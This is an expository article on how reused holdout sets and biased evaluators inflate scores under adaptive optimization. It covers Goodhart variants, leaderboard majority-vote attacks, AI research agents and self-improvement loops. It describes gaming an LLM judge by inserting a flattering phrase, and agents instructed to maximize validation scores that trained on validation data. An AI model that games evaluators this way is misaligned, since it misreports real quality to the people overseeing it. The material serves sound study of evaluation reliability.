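# Holdout validity and exploitable evaluators under adaptive optimization

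## What separates a holdout score from the goal it stands for?

In machine learning, a holdout, or test set, is data that developers set aside while they build a system and then use to score it. They usually split the available data at random into a holdout and a training set, which they use to build the system. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that this works because the system is independent of the holdout data, so its accuracy there is a valid estimate of its accuracy on the population from which the data came.

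*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) calls holdout scores the "iron rule" of the field, since the case for a new algorithm largely depends on its beating the best earlier result on a relevant benchmark. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) lists two long-standing complaints from critics: that researchers come to overfit the test set, and that competitive pressure on a measurement spoils it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. These are different problems, though people often confuse them. Overfitting is an error that comes from scoring on a finite sample, while Goodhart's law concerns a measurement that would mislead even with unlimited data.

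### The two gaps

Take a candidate f, meaning any system up for evaluation, for instance a model that answers questions. Three numbers describe it.

- The goal, G(f), is how good f is by the standard people care about. For the question-answerer this could be the share of questions it answers correctly.
- The metric, M(f), is the average score that a fixed scoring rule gives f over the whole population of test cases.
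- The holdout estimate, M_S(f), is the average score of f on a finite sample S of n test cases that the developers keep aside for evaluation.

Whatever produces the scores is the evaluator. It may be a test suite, a reward model (a model that developers train to predict human preferences) or a language model that acts as judge. Of the three numbers, developers normally see only M_S(f). To find out how far it lies from the goal, add M(f) to the difference and subtract it again:

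M_S(f) − G(f) = [M_S(f) − M(f)] + [M(f) − G(f)]

The bracket M_S(f) − M(f) is the sampling gap, and the bracket M(f) − G(f) is the proxy gap. The identity is algebraic, so it holds for any candidate and any evaluator. It is useful because the two gaps behave differently. The sampling gap depends on which cases landed in S, and it averages to zero over repeated draws if the developers fixed the candidate beforehand. The proxy gap depends only on the candidate, the scoring rule and the population, so drawing a new sample does not change it. The gaps can also have opposite signs, so an unlucky sample can hide part of the amount by which the metric overstates the goal.

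The subtraction assumes that M and G share a scale, as they do when both are shares of correct answers. OpenAI gives "How helpful is this response?" as an example of an objective that takes careful human checking. For a question like that, somebody first has to choose a scale, and the size of the proxy gap depends on the choice. But if the metric ranks two candidates in the opposite order from the goal, rescaling won't fix the disagreement.

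The word "true" causes some confusion here. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), a paper on leaderboards for machine learning competitions, distinguishes a classifier's "empirical loss" on a sample from its "true loss" (a loss is a score where lower is better). The true loss is the population average under a chosen loss function and the labels in hand, so it corresponds to M and does not refer to G. Likewise, in most of the literature on holdouts, a guarantee of accurate estimates of true performance applies to M.

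### A worked example

Suppose the evaluator is a language model that passes or fails each answer. It passes every correct answer, 80% of the wrong answers that contain the phrase "I have double-checked this result", and no other wrong answers. A candidate is right half the time and always uses the phrase. Out of 100 typical answers, the evaluator passes the 50 correct ones and 40 of the 50 wrong ones, so M = 0.90, G = 0.50, and the proxy gap is 0.40.

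Developers who score this candidate on 10,000 fresh test cases will see something very close to 0.90. How close follows from an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963. For scores between 0 and 1, independent test cases, and one candidate that nobody chose by looking at S,

Pr( |M_S(f) − M(f)| > ε ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2ε²n)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 for 95% confidence and solving for ε gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2n), which is 0.0136 when n = 10,000. The holdout score is therefore within about 0.014 of 0.90 with at least 95% probability. A million test cases would shrink this margin to 0.0014 but leave the gap of 0.40 unchanged.

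The inequality does not include G, and its conditions concern only the sampling. If a judge passed answers by flipping a coin, those conditions would still hold, and every candidate's holdout score would be about 0.50, however good its answers were. Gold labels would help. These are scores from a trusted source that people treat as measuring the goal itself. If an expert regraded only 100 randomly chosen answers, the same formula would give a margin of 0.136, which is wide but easily small enough to tell 0.50 from 0.90.

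The proxy gap also depends on the candidate, a fact that talk of "a biased judge" tends to obscure. Write a for a candidate's accuracy and p for the share of its wrong answers that contain the phrase. Then

M = a + 0.8 · p · (1 − a)

and the proxy gap is 0.8 · p · (1 − a). For a candidate that never uses the phrase the gap is zero, and the judge is a perfect instrument. A candidate of that sort with 85% accuracy scores 0.85 and ranks below the half-right one at 0.90. For candidates that always use the phrase the formula reduces to M = 0.8 + 0.2a. Ten more points of accuracy then buy only two points of score, and a candidate that is wrong every single time still gets 0.80.

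A judge that passes 80% of all wrong answers, whatever their wording, would inflate every score below 1 but still rank the candidates correctly, because M would still rise with G. The phrase can distort the ranking because only some candidates use it. An exploitable bias is an error like this one, which points in a consistent direction, so a search can raise scores by seeking it.

### What changes when the scores steer the search

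The discussion so far has covered candidates that existed before anyone drew the sample. In practice, developers score a candidate, look at the result, change something and score again. Each request to the holdout for a score is a query, and a search in which later candidates depend on the scores of earlier ones is adaptive optimization. Blum and Hardt write this dependence as f_t = A(f_1, R_1, …, f_{t−1}, R_{t−1}), where each f is a candidate, each R is its score, and A is any rule for producing the next candidate, such as an engineer's hunch, a tuning script or a learning algorithm. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) gives machine learning competitions as a clear example. On Kaggle, which hosts them, participants submit predictions, see a score on a public leaderboard, and submit again.

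Optimization is adaptive when earlier scores influence which outputs are tried next, as in a search that uses the winner's score to design the next round. Best-of-n sampling, which OpenAI describes as perhaps the simplest way to optimize a proxy, is not adaptive. It draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, so no output depends on another's score.

Adaptivity can widen the sampling gap because each score reveals a little about S, so later candidates can come to fit the accidents of that sample. Hoeffding's inequality then no longer applies directly. *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, explains that for any fixed function the sample average concentrates around the population average, but that this stops being true once the function may depend on the sample.

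The proxy gap can widen without any such trouble. Suppose a developer has an unlimited supply of test cases and scores every candidate on 10,000 new ones. The starting candidate is right half the time, never uses the phrase, and scores about 0.50. One variant happens to put the phrase in a tenth of its wrong answers, which raises M to 0.54. The margin on each score is only 0.014, so the developer can detect the gain, keeps the variant and builds on it. Later variants use the phrase more, and the score climbs towards 0.90 while accuracy stays at one half. Each score is as accurate as we would expect from Hoeffding's inequality. A bigger holdout doesn't prevent this, because the precision that makes small real improvements detectable also makes gains from the phrase detectable. With only 100 cases, the margin would have been 0.136, too wide to detect the early gain of 0.04.

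Testing on fresh data separates the two effects. If a candidate has only fitted chance features of S, its score falls back when developers test it on a new sample from the same population. The half-right candidate with the phrase scores 0.90 again because the same judge scores it.

All of this assumes a fixed population of test cases. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) makes the same assumption, with samples drawn independently from one unknown distribution. If users' questions drift away from those in the test population, M no longer describes the candidate in use, which adds a source of error that neither gap captures. The assumption rules out this drift, but it covers only the questions. A search can still change the answers without limit, so the phrase can spread through them while the questions stay the same.

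### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The better-known version is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) found that such statements cover several different mechanisms and distinguished four of them. In their set-up, a regulator wants states of the world with a high G but cannot observe G, so it admits only states where a proxy M exceeds some threshold. A developer who releases any candidate that scores well enough is in the same position as the regulator, with candidates in place of states.

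Regressional Goodhart is the mildest variant, in which selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for the error in that measure. Manheim and Garrabrant model it as M = G + noise, so a candidate with a very high M probably has a high G and probably also has high noise. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Taller players tend to be better, but the chosen team will play worse than the general trend led the coach to expect. If goal and noise follow normal distributions with the same spread, on average half of any candidate's lead over the average M is noise. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that this affects every inexact metric. A Bayesian estimate, which pulls extreme readings back towards typical values, does not necessarily lead to a better team, but Demski and Garrabrant add that it removes the predictable disappointment,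 provided that one can trust the prior and do the computation.

In extremal Goodhart, optimization reaches cases where the usual relation between metric and goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may be accurate on ordinary days but read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so storm damage estimates based on its readings will be wrong in the worst storms. Sometimes the relation was only an approximation that was good in the familiar range, and sometimes it was correct there but something changes beyond a boundary. Demski and Garrabrant find this variant especially worrying because weak optimization may not reveal it.

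Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises a metric in a way that does not affect the goal it was correlated with. For example, a teacher who changes the grades in the register teaches students nothing and makes the grades worthless as a sign of learning. Manheim and Garrabrant also include less blatant interventions. A teacher who drills general test-taking skill acts on a shared cause of two test scores, and afterwards one score predicts the other less well.

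In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with its own aims deliberately manipulates the metric. The standard example, which Manheim and Garrabrant qualify as "supposed", is that the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them. The EA Forum entry on Goodhart's law gives a more ordinary, hypothetical example, in which a university promotes researchers by their number of papers and some of them split one paper into three. Adversarial Goodhart is the variant closest to Campbell's law, an older, related law which holds that the more weight a social indicator carries in decisions, the more people will corrupt it.

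Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the variants tend to appear in roughly this order as optimization grows stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. In a real case they are hard to tell apart, and any of them could produce the judge's gap of 0.40 in the worked example. Someone might pick the top scorer from a large batch of candidates in which use of the phrase varies by chance (regressional). A developer might notice that high scorers use the phrase and add it to every answer (causal). The judge's designers might have checked it only on answers where the phrase accompanied correct work, before a search moved on to answers where it did not (extremal). Or a supplier whose payment depends on the score might learn how the judge behaves and insert the phrase on purpose (adversarial). The final candidate and its scores would be the same in each case, but the remedies would differ,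 and so would how much a well-kept holdout could help.

### Two separate literatures

Work on reusing holdouts began in statistics and theoretical computer science in 2014, prompted by concern about false findings in science, where researchers choose their hypotheses after looking at the data. Dwork and colleagues made this concern precise by asking how many averages n samples can estimate correctly when each average is chosen based on earlier answers. In 2015, Blum and Hardt extended the question to competition leaderboards.

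The writing on proxies has older roots in economics and social science. It reached AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, partly through a taxonomy that Scott Garrabrant posted online on 30 December 2017 and later developed with David Manheim. The two literatures both use M but otherwise share little notation. Dwork and colleagues bound the distance from M_S to M and need no symbol for the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant study the distance from M to G, and their regulator observes M directly, without a sample.

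## How does reusing a holdout make its scores wrong, and how often does it happen?

Scoring many candidates on one holdout is not a problem in itself. Suppose a developer writes down k candidates before anyone draws the sample S, and then scores all of them on it. Hoeffding's inequality holds for each candidate. The chance that at least one score is badly off is at most the sum of the k separate chances, a step that statisticians call the union bound:

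Pr( some |M_S(f_i) − M(f_i)| > ε ) ≤ 2k · exp(−2ε²n)

With n = 10,000 test cases, the 95% margin is 0.014 for one candidate, 0.023 for a thousand and 0.030 for a million. It grows slowly because it depends on k only through the logarithm of k. The developer could pick the best of a million candidates prepared in advance and still know its M to within three points. This guarantee does not hold under adaptive optimization.

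### Why Hoeffding's inequality stops applying

Hoeffding's inequality covers only a candidate that does not depend on S. As an extreme example of dependence, suppose the questions are yes/no and a candidate stores the right answers to the cases in S and flips a coin on all others. Its holdout score is 1, but its M is about one half. This does not contradict the inequality, because any particular list of answers written down before S was drawn would almost certainly have scored near one half. Some list always matches S perfectly, but which one depends on S.

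The union bound still works if it covers every candidate that the search could have reached, whatever scores had come back. Blum and Hardt picture these candidates as a tree. The root is the developer's first candidate, each possible score opens a branch, and at the end of the branch sits the candidate that the developer would submit after seeing that score. If a score can take v different values, k queries can lead to as many as v^k final candidates. The 95% margin for the final one is then

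ε = √( (k · ln v + ln 40) / 2n )

Now k is outside the logarithm, so the margin grows like √(k/n). With n = 4,000 and the coarsest possible feedback, a yes or no to each query (v = 2), the margin after a thousand queries is 0.295, compared with 0.036 for a thousand candidates prepared in advance. The larger figure is an upper bound, and most searches will stay far below it. Blum and Hardt devised an attack that shows how far a very simple search can get.

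### The majority-vote attack

Think of a competition with n yes/no test cases whose labels the host keeps secret. A participant submits a list of n answers and gets back the share that is right. The attack needs no training data and no look at the cases:

1. Write k lists of random answers, flipping a coin for each case.
2. Submit the lists and record their scores.
3. Keep every list that scores at least one half.
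4. For each case, take the answer that most of the kept lists give, and submit the resulting list.

Suppose n = 4,000 and k = 1,000. A random list scores 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), or 0.0079. The lists that score above 0.5 exceed it by about 0.4/√n on average, or 0.0063, so each answer in a kept list is right with probability 0.5063. About 500 lists are kept. On any one case, the right answer gets, on average, about 3.2 more votes than an even split would give it, and the standard deviation of the vote count is 11.2. That lead is 0.28 standard deviations, so the majority is right with probability 0.61.

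For general k and n the same calculation puts the lead at 0.56 · √(k/n) standard deviations. While k is small compared with n, the score of the final list is therefore close to

M_S ≈ 1/2 + 0.23 · √(k/n)

The square root appears because the combined edge grows in proportion to the number of lists, while the noise grows only with the square root of that number. Cases outside S had no influence on which lists were kept, so on those cases the kept lists are still coin flips, and so is their majority vote. M therefore stays at one half, and the whole rise in the score on S is sampling gap.

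| Queries k (n = 4,000) | Best single random list | Majority of the kept lists | Score on fresh cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.512 | 0.511 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.520 | 0.536 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.526 | 0.611 | 0.50 |
| 4,000 | 0.529 | 0.714 | 0.50 |

Picking the best of 4,000 random lists gains less than three points, which is consistent with the union bound. Combining the lists that score above 0.5 gains 21 points, even though only the last submission depends on earlier scores. An attacker can do better by also using the lists that score below 0.5, with every answer reversed. This turns a score of 0.49 into 0.51 and doubles the number of useful votes. With this method, the final list scores about 0.655 after a thousand queries.

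Blum and Hardt ran the attack on a simulated competition with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which were used to score the public leaderboard. The leaderboard followed Kaggle's rules and gave the final list a strongly biased score, but the list did about as well as chance on the other 8,000 labels. The attacker did not need to know which labels were public. Kaggle's rounding of scores to five decimals did not prevent the attack, which works whenever scores are accurate to within 1/√n, here 0.016. Kaggle's main defence was to limit how often a team could submit, and the formula above shows why that helps.

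### The barrier near n² queries

To protect a holdout, a host could add noise to the scores, round them heavily or refuse some queries, but Moritz Hardt and Jonathan Ullman (2014) and then Thomas Steinke and Ullman (2015) proved limits on all such schemes. As Blum and Hardt state the result, no computationally efficient method can keep its error small on more than n^(2+o(1)) adaptively chosen functions, where n is the number of cases in the holdout and o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as n grows. For 4,000 cases, n² is 16 million.

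The proofs build on fingerprinting codes, which cryptographers devised to trace pirated copies. An analyst can design queries so that accurate answers reveal which cases are in the sample, then ask a question on which those cases are unrepresentative. The argument assumes a hostile analyst and a method that must answer every query accurately and run in a reasonable time. The proof that no such method exists also relies on a standard assumption, of the kind used in cryptography, that certain problems are computationally hard.

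Relaxing a condition can remove the barrier. In 2014 Dwork and colleagues gave a slow method whose error grows only with a power of log k, although the error also depends on the number of possible test cases. Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, has to be accurate only about the best score so far, rather than about every query.

The best known efficient methods that answer every query come close to the barrier. Dwork and colleagues also gave an efficient method with an error of order (k/n²)^(1/5), ignoring logarithmic factors, which becomes useless only as k approaches n². Raw scores published by a host become unreliable much sooner, when k is a sizeable fraction of n.

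### The replications of 2019

These results describe what a hostile or unlucky analyst could do. By the late 2010s, machine learning researchers had been reusing the same few test sets for years, so it was possible to check the effect of reuse in practice. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reviews two large checks from 2019.

Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images, by following the original procedures. Existing models did noticeably worse on the new images, but a model that beat another on the old test set usually beat it on the new one too. If years of reuse had caused the drop, the gains on the old test sets should have shrunk or vanished on the new ones, since part of each gain would have come from fitting the old sample. Their survival suggests that most of the drop had another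 cause, such as new images that were slightly harder than the old ones. The new test sets would then represent a somewhat different population, so M itself would have changed.

Kaggle computes its public leaderboard on one part of each test set and its final ranking on another, private part. Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared the two across more than a hundred competitions and found similar results, with little evidence of substantial overfitting.

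Blum and Hardt had earlier examined a competition on predicting the quality of photos, in which 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions against a public set of 3,600 cases. On a yes/no task of that size, a single attacker with as many queries could have raised the public score of a random list of answers to about 65%. In the real competition, the public scores were, if anything, slightly worse than the private ones, and the difference was no larger than chance would explain. Among the leaders on the private data, only the submissions ranked eighth and ninth differed significantly from the first after a correction for multiple comparisons, so the holdout was too small to settle the order at the top.

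### Research agents with little feedback

The evidence from 2019 concerns people, who tire and submit a limited number of candidates. Bertran and colleagues asked whether automated research agents overfit, and why they might not. In their experiments, an instance of the language model Claude Opus, called the explorer, edits a training script, trains a model, receives its score on a validation set and decides what to try next. The validation set is the reused sample S. The explorer can query it but cannot see its cases, and the researchers check for overfitting on another set that the explorer cannot query. The experiments covered eight tasks, including predicting income from census data, classifying images and training a small language model.

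Under this regime, the scores on the two sets stayed close together on all eight tasks, through up to several hundred rounds of search. Bertran and colleagues propose that this happens because successful strategies have short descriptions. Suppose the final model depends on the validation set only through a message, which must be one of N messages fixed beforehand. Then the search could have produced at most N models, and the union bound gives a margin of √(ln(2N/δ) / 2n), where δ is the accepted chance of error. This is the same count of reachable candidates as in the tree above, with messages in place of sequences of scores. A longer search doesn't widen the margin, as long as its result fits into a short message.

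To test this, a second instance summarized the explorer's strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or fragments of words). A fresh instance, the reproducer, received the summary and the training data but had no access to the explorer's code or the validation set. With 32 tokens, the reproducer matched the explorer's score within 5% or beat it at 38 of the 41 points where the explorer had set a new best. With an empty summary, it only matched the explorer's first attempt. In the language-modelling task, the explorer had departed from the defaults in about thirty ways, yet the reproducer could still match the result with a 16-token summary, though not with 8 tokens.

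Bertran and colleagues also replaced the explorer's scores with one bit for each model, which showed whether the model had beaten the best one so far. The results on the unqueried set were as good as with full scores, or slightly better, on all eight tasks.

The majority-vote attack also needs only one bit per query, so the one-bit limit alone cannot explain the small errors in the one-bit experiment. In the attack, the answer is "yes" about half the time, and a thousand queries can produce 2^1000 different sequences of answers. In the experiment, a "yes" requires a new best score, which becomes rarer as queries continue. With at most 50 queries and 7 improvements, there are about 14 million ways to place the improvements, which gives a margin of 4.7 points on 5,000 cases. A sharper inequality for accuracies far from one half reduces the margins to between 0.6 and 2.5 points. On the five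 classification tasks, validation and check scores differed by 0 to 1.9 points, within the margin each time.

The guarantee for short summaries is much weaker. If any sequence of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 counts as a possible message, the margin on 5,000 cases is almost 20 points. Bertran and colleagues call this bound loose and note that it covers only the reproducer's model, so the case for the explorer's own model is empirical. The validation sets were also large for the number of queries. Even a deliberate majority-vote attack with 300 queries would gain only five to six points against 5,000 yes/no cases, and less than two against 50,000. Part of the good result may therefore be due to the size of the sets rather than to the agents.

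The experiment that could have refuted the theory is more convincing. Bertran and colleagues gave explorers the validation cases themselves and told them to maximize the validation score at all costs. The explorers trained on those cases, and at 38 of 102 checkpoints the validation score was more than 10% better than the check score. If such gains come from peculiarities of the sample, a reproducer given only a short summary should lose them. Reproduction from a 128-token summary failed at all 38 of these checkpoints, and at 6 of the other 64, which were false alarms.

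This test covers blatant misuse, and the whole argument assumes that the agents have no outside knowledge of the validation data. A language model's training data may have included parts of a public benchmark. Bertran and colleagues give reasons to doubt that this mattered here, but say that only data collected after the model's training would settle the question.

### Self-improvement loops with small selection sets

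The results differ when the sample is small. Many systems now improve themselves by rewriting their own instructions, scoring the rewrites on a handful of tasks and keeping whichever scores best. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studied such loops with Qwen language models. In each of 20 rounds, called generations, a model was given its current instruction and four of its mistakes, and wrote four new versions of the instruction. Scores on a selection set of n items, the same in every generation, determined whether one of these versions replaced the current instruction. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types, sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types and solving school mathematics problems. Hu and Tang measured true accuracy on 600 items that the loops never used.

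They compared the improvement that the selection set showed after 19 generations with the improvement on unused items:

| Items in the selection set | Runs | Average true gain (points) | Average overstatement (points) | Typical error of one run's reported gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 151 | 6.2 | 10.8 | 15.5 |
| 64 | 151 | 9.6 | 6.1 | 9.0 |
| 256 | 55 | 14.2 | 1.8 | 4.7 |

With 16 items, a loop that had improved by about 6 points appeared to have improved by 17. The rows are not quite comparable, because the smaller sets include runs with cautious rules for accepting a rewrite, while all the runs with 256 items kept whatever scored better. In the preregistered part of Hu and Tang's study, the final selection score of loops with this simple rule exceeded true accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 items and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

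Most of this error is the winner's curse, the bias that comes from picking the best of several noisy measurements. The difference between two instructions varies so much from item to item that its average over 16 items has a standard error of roughly 4 to 11 points. After the first generation, only 4 to 39% of the rewrites were real improvements. When most candidates are slightly worse than the current instruction and the noise is several points, the candidate that looks best usually does so because of luck. Hu and Tang's model of this process predicted that, with 16 items, the measured gain of a replacement accepted in the first generation would be 9.0 points too high. The observed average was 9.1, although the prediction could be off by several points in individual settings.

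The first generation involves no reuse, so those 9 points would appear even with a fresh selection set. When Hu and Tang drew a new selection set for every generation in one setting, the loops ended with a smaller true gain than loops that reused one set (14.4 points against 21.3). The loops with new sets replaced their instruction twice as often, and a larger share of the replacements did harm. A plausible reason is that on a reused set the current instruction keeps its lucky score, so a challenger has to be much better to replace it. The comparison has three runs per arm and Hu and Tang treat it as exploratory, but it suggests that reuse may not be the only cause of a bad loop.

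Some loops with inflated scores still improved the instruction. On question types, even loops with 16 items gained about 14 points of true accuracy, because the starting instruction was a single sentence and almost any sensible rewrite was better. On bank messages, loops with 16 items raised their selection scores by 12.5 points but ended 0.6 points below their starting accuracy. When a newer model started from an already competent instruction, selection scores in four runs with 16 items rose by an average of 12.5 points on question types and 14.1 on bank messages, while true accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

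GEPA, a method for optimizing prompts, behaved similarly in Hu and Tang's tests. With 16 validation items, it appeared to gain 18.8 points on bank messages but actually gained 1.2. GEPA's developers report accuracy on separate test sets, so these inflated validation scores don't cast doubt on their published results.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, argue that confusion about reported scores comes partly from asking the wrong question. A developer who reports the winner's score is describing the candidate that looked best on one sample. A buyer wants to know what accuracy to expect on new tasks after running the same search with the same budget and deploying whatever it returns. The two numbers estimate the same thing when nobody searches, but a search makes the winner's score too high on average and can reverse comparisons between tuned and untuned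 systems.

### Feedback on many criteria

Blum and Hardt offered an explanation for the good record of public leaderboards. If researchers react only when a new model clearly beats the previous best, they learn little about the test set, because such improvements are rare. Allouah and Duchi (2026) point out in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that this protection depends on a single definition of "best". Many language model benchmarks now report a separate score for each task and let users decide how to weigh them.

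Suppose three models arrive in turn, with error rates on two tasks of (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1). If the leaderboard averages the two tasks, the models score 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, so the second sets a record and the third does not. But the third is the best for anyone who cares only about the second task. A leaderboard that serves such users has to publish something about the third model, which reveals a little more about the test set. More models can be best at something as the number of criteria grows.

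Allouah and Duchi showed how large a test set must be to keep the best-so-far scores accurate under every weighting of the criteria after k submissions. For a fixed number of criteria, it has to grow only with log k. Once the number of criteria reaches some constant times log k, it has to grow with √k. This is equivalent to the barrier near n² queries, because a test set of n cases that supports about n² queries needs about √k cases to support k. Few criteria are enough to reach this threshold, because the logarithm of 30,000 submissions is only about 10, although the constant in front of it is not known. The test set still has to grow with √k even if only the name of the approximate winner is published.

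They then attacked stored results from four real benchmarks. Each submission was a router, a rule that sends every prompt to one of two existing models, and they chose the rules at random. Submissions took almost no compute because both models' scores on every item were already recorded. The final router followed the majority of the rules that had received favourable feedback, as in Blum and Hardt's attack.

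Allouah and Duchi compared two kinds of feedback. Scalar feedback released a score only when a router set a new record on the overall average. Pareto feedback released a router's scores on all tasks unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on at least one. A false winner is a final router that ranked first against the real models on the reused data but not on data the attack had not used.

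| Benchmark | Score gap, Pareto (points) | Score gap, scalar (points) | False winners, Pareto | False winners, scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 6.4 | 3.9 | 93% | 56% |
| LiveBench | 10.5 | 7.2 | 88% | 76% |
| HELM Lite | 4.6 | 2.0 | 99% | 1% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 11.9 | 3.5 | 100% | 61% |

The score gap is the 90th percentile, over 250 trials, of the largest difference between the best score on the leaderboard and the best score on untouched data. The final router did not rank first on the untouched data in any trial. Scalar feedback was safer than Pareto feedback on all four benchmarks, but it still produced false winners in more than half the trials on three of them. Requiring each improvement to exceed a margin helped scalar feedback more. On HELM Capabilities, a margin of half a point cut false winners to 8% with scalar feedback and to 67% with Pareto feedback.

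These were deliberate attacks, with 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on the other three. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the same weakness. But their results limit what one can infer from the 2019 results on ImageNet and Kaggle, because those benchmarks mostly gave researchers one number to improve.

### When reuse does little harm

A holdout is safest when it is large relative to the number of queries. To keep the gain from the basic majority-vote attack below one point, a host needs about 500 cases per query. That is far more than most benchmarks have, but ordinary researchers have managed with much less because they don't behave like attackers. Bertran and colleagues collect several explanations. Horia Mania and colleagues showed in 2019 that models in realistic projects tend to make the same predictions, so a thousand submissions may amount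 to far fewer distinct candidates. Blum and Hardt had likewise noticed that the best submissions in the photo competition failed on roughly the same cases. Vitaly Feldman and colleagues showed, also in 2019, that tasks with many possible answers are harder to exploit than yes/no tasks, and ImageNet has a thousand classes.

How developers use the scores matters as much as how many they see. If they react only to clear improvements on one overall score, they learn little about S. Scoring on several criteria weakens this protection, and it disappears if developers can read the test cases or train on them.

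The real differences between candidates also have to be larger than the noise. In Bertran and colleagues' experiments, the explorer chose among strategies with large effects, using at least 5,000 cases. Hu and Tang's loops had to distinguish between rewrites of one paragraph using as few as 16 cases. More careful rules for accepting a rewrite did not reliably improve the outcome of their whole runs.

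Where these conditions are in doubt, a small amount of untouched data can correct the reported gain. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. For a loop with 16 selection items, this took 128 extra evaluations, a tenth as many as the search used. It removed the average overstatement and reduced the typical error of a reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. The remaining error is still about as large as the average true gain in those runs, and Hu and Tang estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred items.

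## How can a holdout be reused and still be trusted?

The safest score comes from test cases that have not influenced any earlier decision, but fresh cases run out quickly. A developer who splits 10,000 cases into 1,000 sets can check 1,000 candidates on ten cases each, and Hoeffding's inequality then gives a margin of 0.43 on every score. Several methods instead use all 10,000 cases for every candidate and limit how much information the search gets about the sample S, either by returning shorter answers or by adding noise to them.

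The guarantees require a sample drawn independently from a fixed population ("n i.i.d. draws" in Blum and Hardt) and a fixed scoring rule ("a loss function with bounded range"). Ten questions about the same document are not ten independent draws, so counting them as ten makes the margins look smaller than they are. If developers replace the judge halfway through a search, the scores before and after the change estimate different metrics. Information about the sample must also reach the search only through the answers to its queries, which rules out reading the failed cases or having seen them in training.

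### Counting the bits that reach the search

The host keeps the sample and answers queries. If the host answers each query with a single bit showing whether the candidate beat the best one so far, the candidates the search can reach form a tree with two branches after each query, like the one Blum and Hardt describe. The developer could in principle write down this tree before anyone draws the sample, by running the search on every possible sequence of answers and listing what it proposes.

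Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, derives an error bound from this tree. A search that receives k bits can reach at most 2^(k+1) candidates, including the one it started from. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, the chance that any of them has a holdout score more than r above its M is at most 2^(k+1) · exp(−2r²n). Setting this equal to β, the failure probability that the developer accepts, gives

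r = √( ((k + 1) · ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / 2n )

for scores between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − β, no candidate that the search tries has a holdout score more than r above its true M. The formula covers overstatement only, which is the error that a search for high scores tends to produce. It holds for any search, including a hostile one, because the count of reachable candidates does not depend on how the search chooses among them.

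With k = 10 and β = 0.05, the numerator is 11 × 0.693 + 2.996 = 10.62. A tolerated error of 0.1 requires n = 10.62 / (2 × 0.01), or about 530 test cases. A single candidate fixed in advance would need 150 cases for the same one-sided margin, so ten rounds of adaptive search require about 380 more. Each further bit adds 35 cases if the tolerated error is 0.1, and 866 if it is 0.02.

| Bits that reach the search | Cases needed for an error of 0.1 | Cases needed for an error of 0.02 |
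|---|---|---|
| 10 | 531 | 13,275 |
| 100 | 3,650 | 91,254 |
| 1,000 | 34,842 | 871,045 |

For a fixed n, the error grows with √k. The majority-vote attack produces a sampling gap of the same order, so no bound that holds for every possible search can grow more slowly.

The bound depends on how many bits the host's answers could contain, so detailed feedback weakens it considerably. In Gallego's experiments, a language model rewrote programs for graphics processors and received speed measurements after every round. Ten rounds with three measurements each, stored as 64-bit numbers, come to 1,920 bits. A guarantee to within 0.1 would then take about 67,000 test configurations, but the search had three. Most of the 64 bits in each measurement aren't useful, so a host can easily reduce the total by rounding. A score rounded to a whole percentage point has 101 possible values, which takes less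 than 7 bits.

The holdout can be even smaller when its answers rarely change. Dwork and colleagues use this fact in a method called SparseValidate. The analyst submits yes/no questions about the holdout, such as whether a model has overfitted, and the host stops answering after B answers of "yes". With 1,000 questions and at most ten "yes" answers, there are about 2.7 × 10^23 possible sequences of answers, which corresponds to 78 bits, compared with 1,000 bits for unrestricted answers. This reduces the number of cases needed for an error of 0.1 from about 34,800 to about 2,900.

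Their argument also applies beyond averages. Suppose that, for every fixed input, a mistake such as rejecting a true null hypothesis has probability at most β. If the input can depend on the sample only through one of N possible messages, the mistake has probability at most N · β.

A developer can also reduce error by adapting less often. Blum and Hardt cite a 2014 method whose error grows with √(r · log k / n), where r is the number of rounds in which the analyst reacts to earlier answers and k is the number of queries. The method splits the sample. For example, a developer with 10,000 cases could test 1,000 candidates in ten batches of 100 and score each batch on a separate set of 1,000 cases. Each candidate is then independent of the cases used to score it, and the 95% margin is 0.073. If the developer instead used all 10,000 cases every time and reacted to 1,000 separate one-bit answers,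 the bound above would be 0.19.

### Differential privacy

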